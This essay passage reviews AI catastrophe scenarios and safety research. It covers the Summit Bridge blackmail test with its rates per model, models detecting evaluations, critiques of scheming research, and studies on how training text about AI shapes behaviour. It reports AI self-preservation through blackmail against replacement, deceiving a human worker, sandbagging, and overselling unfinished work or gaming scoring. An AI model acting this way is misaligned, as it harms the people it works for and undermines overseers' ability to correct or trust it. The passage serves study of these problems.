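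Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, criticize the book more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that it offers parables where it needs evidence, and that its theory makes no predictions that could be proven false before the catastrophe. Many chapters do open with a parable, but the main support for the claim about training is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced people who use contraception. Evolution really happened, so the analogy isn't fictional evidence, but it is a single case, and AI developers can inspect and retrain their models in ways that evolution can't.

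The usual reply to such complaints is that an argument about how something works needs no precedent, and it is true that an event can be predictable before it has ever happened. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb in 1939, yet physicists already had reason to expect that one was possible, because a reaction grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other atom to split. But they also had experiments showing that a splitting uranium atom releases two or more neutrons on average. Without that measurement, they could have concluded only that a bomb was possible if the number was high enough.

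The argument about training has no equivalent number for how often training produces aims that are both wrong and lasting. Experiments on current models give some idea, including those in which models cheated at chess or resisted shutdown until researchers told them more firmly to allow it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that good behaviour in today's models is little reassurance about a superintelligence, which would have options that today's models lack. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, bad behaviour in today's models is only weak evidence for the argument.

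Sable, Clippy and Agent-4 reach the same outcome in different ways. Clippy escapes within a day, while Agent-4 sees no reason to leave a company that keeps giving it more responsibility. This variety helps answer the conjunction objection, because it suggests that many stories could lead to the same result. But the writers know one another's work, so the agreement between their stories is weak evidence. In all three stories, conveniently, people can't read what the AI is thinking. If developers can keep the AI's thinking readable, all three plots run into problems early.

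### Sets of scenarios

Some organisations avoid relying on a single plot by choosing a few uncertainties first and writing a story for each combination. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses two. One is whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in ability or progress levels off. The other is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or many compete. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings. *AI 2027* also has two endings, but they share everything up to October 2027, so it offers no alternative scenario for a reader who doubts the fast takeoff.

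In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published a set of scenarios for 2030 based on five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how safe it is and who has access to it. In one scenario, AI turns out to be a disappointment. Bostrom thought people overlook futures like this one because they make dull stories.

A set of scenarios still depends on its authors' choices. Five uncertainties with only two settings each give 32 combinations, and the Office for Science wrote up five of them. Giving five scenarios equal space also doesn't mean each has a 20% chance. Sets tend to lead to general advice, too. The Centre for Future Generations recommends more resilience in cybersecurity, the economy and public institutions, which makes sense in nearly any future but doesn't specify what a government should give up for it. *AI 2040* is much more specific, but it was worked out for only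 one world.

The two methods would be more useful together. Someone could apply Plan A to the Centre for Future Generations' slower futures, in which AI research levels off by itself. Governments there would have opened their laboratories to one another and held back useful technology for years to delay a superintelligence that would not have arrived anyway. Neither kind of scenario alone shows how much would be lost by doing this.

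## Invented companies in AI tests, and fiction in training data

Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide what Agent-4 would do in *AI 2027*. Researchers who have a real model can observe its behaviour instead. They invent a company, its staff and its emails, give the model a job there and record what it does.

Language models also learn from stories about AI. Their training data includes novels, film plots and many essays about dangerous machines. A story that is useless as evidence about AI might therefore still affect how a particular AI behaves.

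### The email agent at Summit Bridge

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study from June 2025, put 16 models from several developers into invented workplaces. In the best-known test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. From the emails, it can learn that the company is taking a more global direction and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a successor that has different goals. It can also learn that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is hiding an affair from his wife.

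Anthropic never told a model to blackmail Johnson, but it closed off most of the alternatives. The emails imply that colleagues have failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive in time, and that anyone who replaced Johnson would do the same. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave. They then ran the test 100 times on each model. In a second version, they gave the model no goal and described its successor as a better system with the same priorities.

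| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with only the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail less often when told not to use people's private affairs as leverage, but it still did so in 37% of runs.

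Anthropic warns that the test may have a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised writers not to hang a gun on the wall unless somebody was going to fire it. A model that has picked up this convention might use the affair because the emails mention it. The runs without a threat don't rule this out. The models didn't use the affair in those runs, but a model following the conventions of a thriller wouldn't have used it either, because the affair has no part in the plot until somebody needs leverage over Johnson.

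### When the model says that the situation is real

A model may realise that it is in a test. To study this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before doing anything else, and ran this version of the test 500 times. The model wrote that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of the runs and that the situation was real in 21.4%, and did not commit to either in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

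The model blackmailed far less when it recognised the scenario as fictional. If it were playing along with an obvious fiction, as people who distrust such tests often suppose, it should have blackmailed more. Anthropic cautiously suggests that its tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in a more realistic setting.

This inference is difficult to support because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements. When the model reasons carefully from the start, it may be more likely both to notice how artificial the emails are and to reject blackmail. Characters in thrillers also believe that what is happening to them is real, so a model writing Alex's part in a thriller would probably say the events were real. To separate the effect of belief from that of carelessness, researchers would have to vary how realistic the emails are, keep the dilemma the same and see whether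 the blackmail rate changes.

The added question also had a large effect of its own. The percentages work out to 59 cases of blackmail in the 107 runs that the model called real, and 21 in the 324 that it called an evaluation. Even if all 69 undecided runs had ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30%, compared with 86% or more without the question. The rate was well below 86% even in the runs the model called real, so raising the possibility of a test may have made the model more careful whatever it concluded.

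These percentages don't forecast how often deployed models will blackmail people, because that also depends on how often the models are in Alex's position. Suppose an AI agent meets such a dilemma once in a million working days and resorts to blackmail 96% of the time. Ten million agents would then produce about ten cases of blackmail a day. If the dilemma arose once in a billion days, there would be about one case every hundred days. The test estimates the 96% but not how often the dilemma arises. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no case of such blackmail outside a test.

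### What the chimpanzee researchers got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models.

The ape researchers had some wonderful anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". But the researchers were fond of their animals and seldom counted how often the signs made no sense. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded every session and found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

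Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming. In a popular anecdote, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and told him it was blind to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to. The researchers treated this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but it might show only that models follow instructions.

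Summerfield and colleagues also complain that an alarming cover story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model has instructions both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, a case in which nobody would be frightened if the model wavered.

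Some of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail study, which reports rates over hundreds of runs and includes a version with no threat and no conflict. But Summerfield and colleagues object that its scenario was contrived, because it blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so nobody knows whether the same model would have behaved this way in a less contrived scenario.

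Defenders of such tests reply that the researchers were looking for a situation in which a model blackmails someone despite being trained not to, and were not trying to measure how models usually behave. One such failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. The defenders accept that a study of how often models misbehave in practice needs much better controls. They also object to the charge that Anthropic had to "admit" the set-up was artificial, since the study discusses this prominently.

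This reply works for Summit Bridge but not for Asimov's "Runaround", because Asimov decided that Speedy would circle the selenium, whereas Claude Opus 4 produced its threats itself. But the reply supports only the modest conclusion that safety training in mid-2025 left a gap. People who cite the 96% as the chance that an AI will turn on its owner are again mistaking the test for a forecast.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly, and even improvises new scenes, isn't a gangster and won't behave like one at home. The defenders agree, but think this makes the tests more important, because users deal with the character. An actor can't hurt anybody by ordering a murder on stage, whereas a model that controls a mailbox while playing Alex will send whatever Alex writes.

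### Tests that look more like ordinary work

Some researchers have since started from real conversations. OpenAI uses one such test in the March 2026 study *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* A model writes the next reply in anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and another model checks the reasoning behind that reply for deception. Real conversations look less like a test, but OpenAI picked ones that reliably bring out deception, so the results don't show how often it happens in everyday use either.

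The problems people report from everyday use are less dramatic than blackmail. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check. This is one researcher's experience, but it comes from real work and doesn't depend on an invented villain or deadline.

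The blackmail test has become less informative as developers have learned to train models that pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did either, after Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas much like the ones in the test. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Two models with nearly the same score could therefore behave quite differently in deployment.

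Publication is also a problem, because a model trained after June 2025 may have read about Kyle Johnson and could recognise the test from the description. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before the study came out, so those models can't have read about it.

### Did the models learn it from stories?

In May 2026 a headline announced that Claude had learned to blackmail "by reading stories about evil AI". The article, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), reported that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues had put it less firmly, writing that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations of AI in this way. With the steps put in, the hypothesis goes roughly like this:

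1. The text that models learn from contains many AIs that lie, seize power or resist being switched off.
2. From this text, a model learns to predict how a character described as an AI will behave.
3. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, mostly in ordinary chats.
4. In a situation unlike those chats, the model falls back on what it learned earlier.
5. The Summit Bridge emails look like the opening of a story about a threatened AI, so the model continues the story.

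Gwern Branwen imagined something similar in a 2022 story, in which a runaway program reads about Clippy and starts to suspect that it is Clippy. The story is not evidence for the hypothesis, but researchers can test the hypothesis by changing a model's training data.

### Training models on more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were far less capable than commercial ones. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including mentions of fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one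 of these models, the documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AIs behaving well in such situations.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer. A language model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. One comes from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations similar to those in about two-thirds of the questions. The rest tested whether the lesson carried over to new situations. The researchers then gave all four models the same chat training and asked the questions again. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

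| What the model read about AI | Situations the added documents covered | New situations | Covered situations, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The clearest result is in the last row, where training on text about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned answers by four-fifths. The improvement carried over to new situations and persisted after chat training. The first two rows also support the hypothesis, because a model trained on little text about AI gave fewer misaligned answers than one trained on the usual amount.

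The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model's answers had become more random rather than more misaligned. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each main kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and two models can differ by a few points by chance. They got a stronger result by adding the bad examples in the last 1% of the initial training. The rate then rose to 74%, well above chance, and was still 43% after chat training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

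Yet when the bad examples were included throughout the initial training, the model ended up showing less bad behaviour (21%) than the one that had never seen them (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. That may be right, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply copied the AIs they read about.

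The study also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news, research papers and safety essays along with novels, and science fiction was only one of many forms among the added documents. When Tice and colleagues added only stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, the stories helped far less than the mixed documents. They offer several possible reasons. Most of a story is about scenery and other characters, the stories had little to do with the situations in the questions, and a model this small may not be able to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own successor.

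### The same texts in a larger model

OpenAI tested the documents from this study on a model about the size of its o4-mini, a reasoning model it had released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three extensively in mathematics and coding, but left out safety training, which could have masked the documents' effect.

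On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic chats, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the copy that wasn't, and the kind of document mostly made no difference. On one test, the copy trained on the bad examples behaved best. A version of the blackmail scenario was an exception, because the good examples helped more there. When the models acted as agents, for instance by writing code, their average scores were about the same.

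OpenAI calls these early negative results and suggests that both kinds of document may work by making the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. Similarly, a lecture about fraud could make an employee more careful whether the accountant in the example went to jail for taking the money or turned it down.

Another possibility is that the documents teach models to recognise tests. Many of the documents describe an AI in the kind of dilemma that safety researchers invent, and a model that has read thousands of them could learn that such a dilemma is usually a test. It might then choose the approved answer in tests and behave no better elsewhere. OpenAI didn't control for this and lists it as future work.

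### Stories about AIs that behave well

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in a test. They considered whether part of the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but came to think that the safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test has the model act on its own with an email account. They argue that the model had no relevant training to draw on, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story.

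They checked this by changing the AI's name in a similar test, where the model could sabotage research. The model misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This fits the idea that training had shaped a character called Claude but not other AI characters, such as Alex in the original study. But the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

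Next they had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The stories weren't about blackmail and didn't resemble the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of them, followed by ordinary chat examples, significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a much larger collection that combined stories with non-fiction documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

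Stories helped here but did little for Tice and colleagues, even though their *Huckleberry Finn* collection was more than sixty times as long as Anthropic's first set of stories. Claude is a much more capable model, and its stories followed a detailed account of good character. Kutasov and colleagues also think it matters that a narrator can explain why a character makes a decision. Adding about 12,000 more stories, in which characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, made misbehaviour 1.3 to 3 times less common. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what made the difference, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

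Their other results suggest that the reasons given in training data matter more than the plots. Training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI always did the right thing, lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of chats, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked as well, even though the chats weren't stories and no AI in them was under threat.

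Other researchers have improved models' behaviour without fiction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced misbehaviour in this kind of test by training models on documents that discuss the rules they should follow. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) got broad improvements by rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios, without training on special documents.

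Showing that a remedy works also doesn't show what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories to the model's training data without removing the bad ones, so their results are compatible with science fiction having done little harm. Tice and colleagues did remove text, but they removed nearly everything about AI, not just fiction. Testing the claim in the headline would require training two models on data that differs only in whether it includes fiction about dangerous AI.

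### Stories with no AI in them

The hypothesis assumes that models learn how to behave from AI characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which they learned from human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude and the helper, still friendly, starts to give subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

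In other stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator hints through body language that the helper dislikes them. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet work after training on these stories, although no character complained about it.

Models copied some characters more than others. The researchers made helpful characters habitually talk about bees and dismissive ones about crows. After training on both, the model was more likely to bring up bees. If this also holds for the books and websites in ordinary training data, HAL 9000 may influence an assistant less than a polite human adviser with a grudge, and a filter that looks for evil robots would miss the adviser. But the researchers wrote these stories for the experiment and used them in brief extra training, so it isn't clear how much one novel matters among billions of other pages.

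### A cause without being evidence

Someone can start a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. The rumour is not evidence about the bank's loans, but the bank may still fail if enough depositors hear it and withdraw their money. Anyone who knows the rumour is spreading has good reason to expect a queue at the bank.

Similarly, a film about a murderous computer is not evidence of what AI must be like, as Yudkowsky argued in 2007. But if a particular model was trained on thousands of such stories, there is some reason to expect it to act like the AIs in them. In the study by Tice and colleagues, ordinary training text about AI made a difference of 14 percentage points before chat training and about 6 afterwards, though fiction accounted for only an unknown part of that.

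What the blackmail study can support depends on why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson. Stuart Russell's coffee robot disables a person because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and this reasoning applies to any capable system with a goal, whatever its training data. The study is a warning about AI in general if Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson for that reason. If the model was continuing a familiar story, the warning is about models trained on human writing, and developers may be able to fix the behavior by changing the training data.

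The two versions of the test offer some evidence about which explanation is right. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 80% of runs when it had a goal that its successor would abandon, and in none when it had no goal and the successor had the same priorities, which is how the coffee robot would behave. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned goal to protect, which looks more like the AI in a film that doesn't want to die. The evidence is ambiguous, because some models wrote that they doubted the company's description of the successor, and a conflict over goals also makes a better story. Both explanations could be right, for different models or even for the same one.

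Fiction explains everyday misbehaviour much less well. A model might claim to have finished a report that is half done, which is not how HAL 9000 misbehaves. Training that rewards work for looking good is a more natural explanation, both for this and for models that game their scoring programs. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its tasks if its training rewarded it for doing so.

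Even if stories about dangerous AI do make models worse, the experiments give writers little reason to stop writing them. Stories like *AI 2027* and Branwen's Clippy are on the internet and so may be in training data, but adding accounts of well-behaved AIs worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of those accounts also have to describe harm, because they show an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it.
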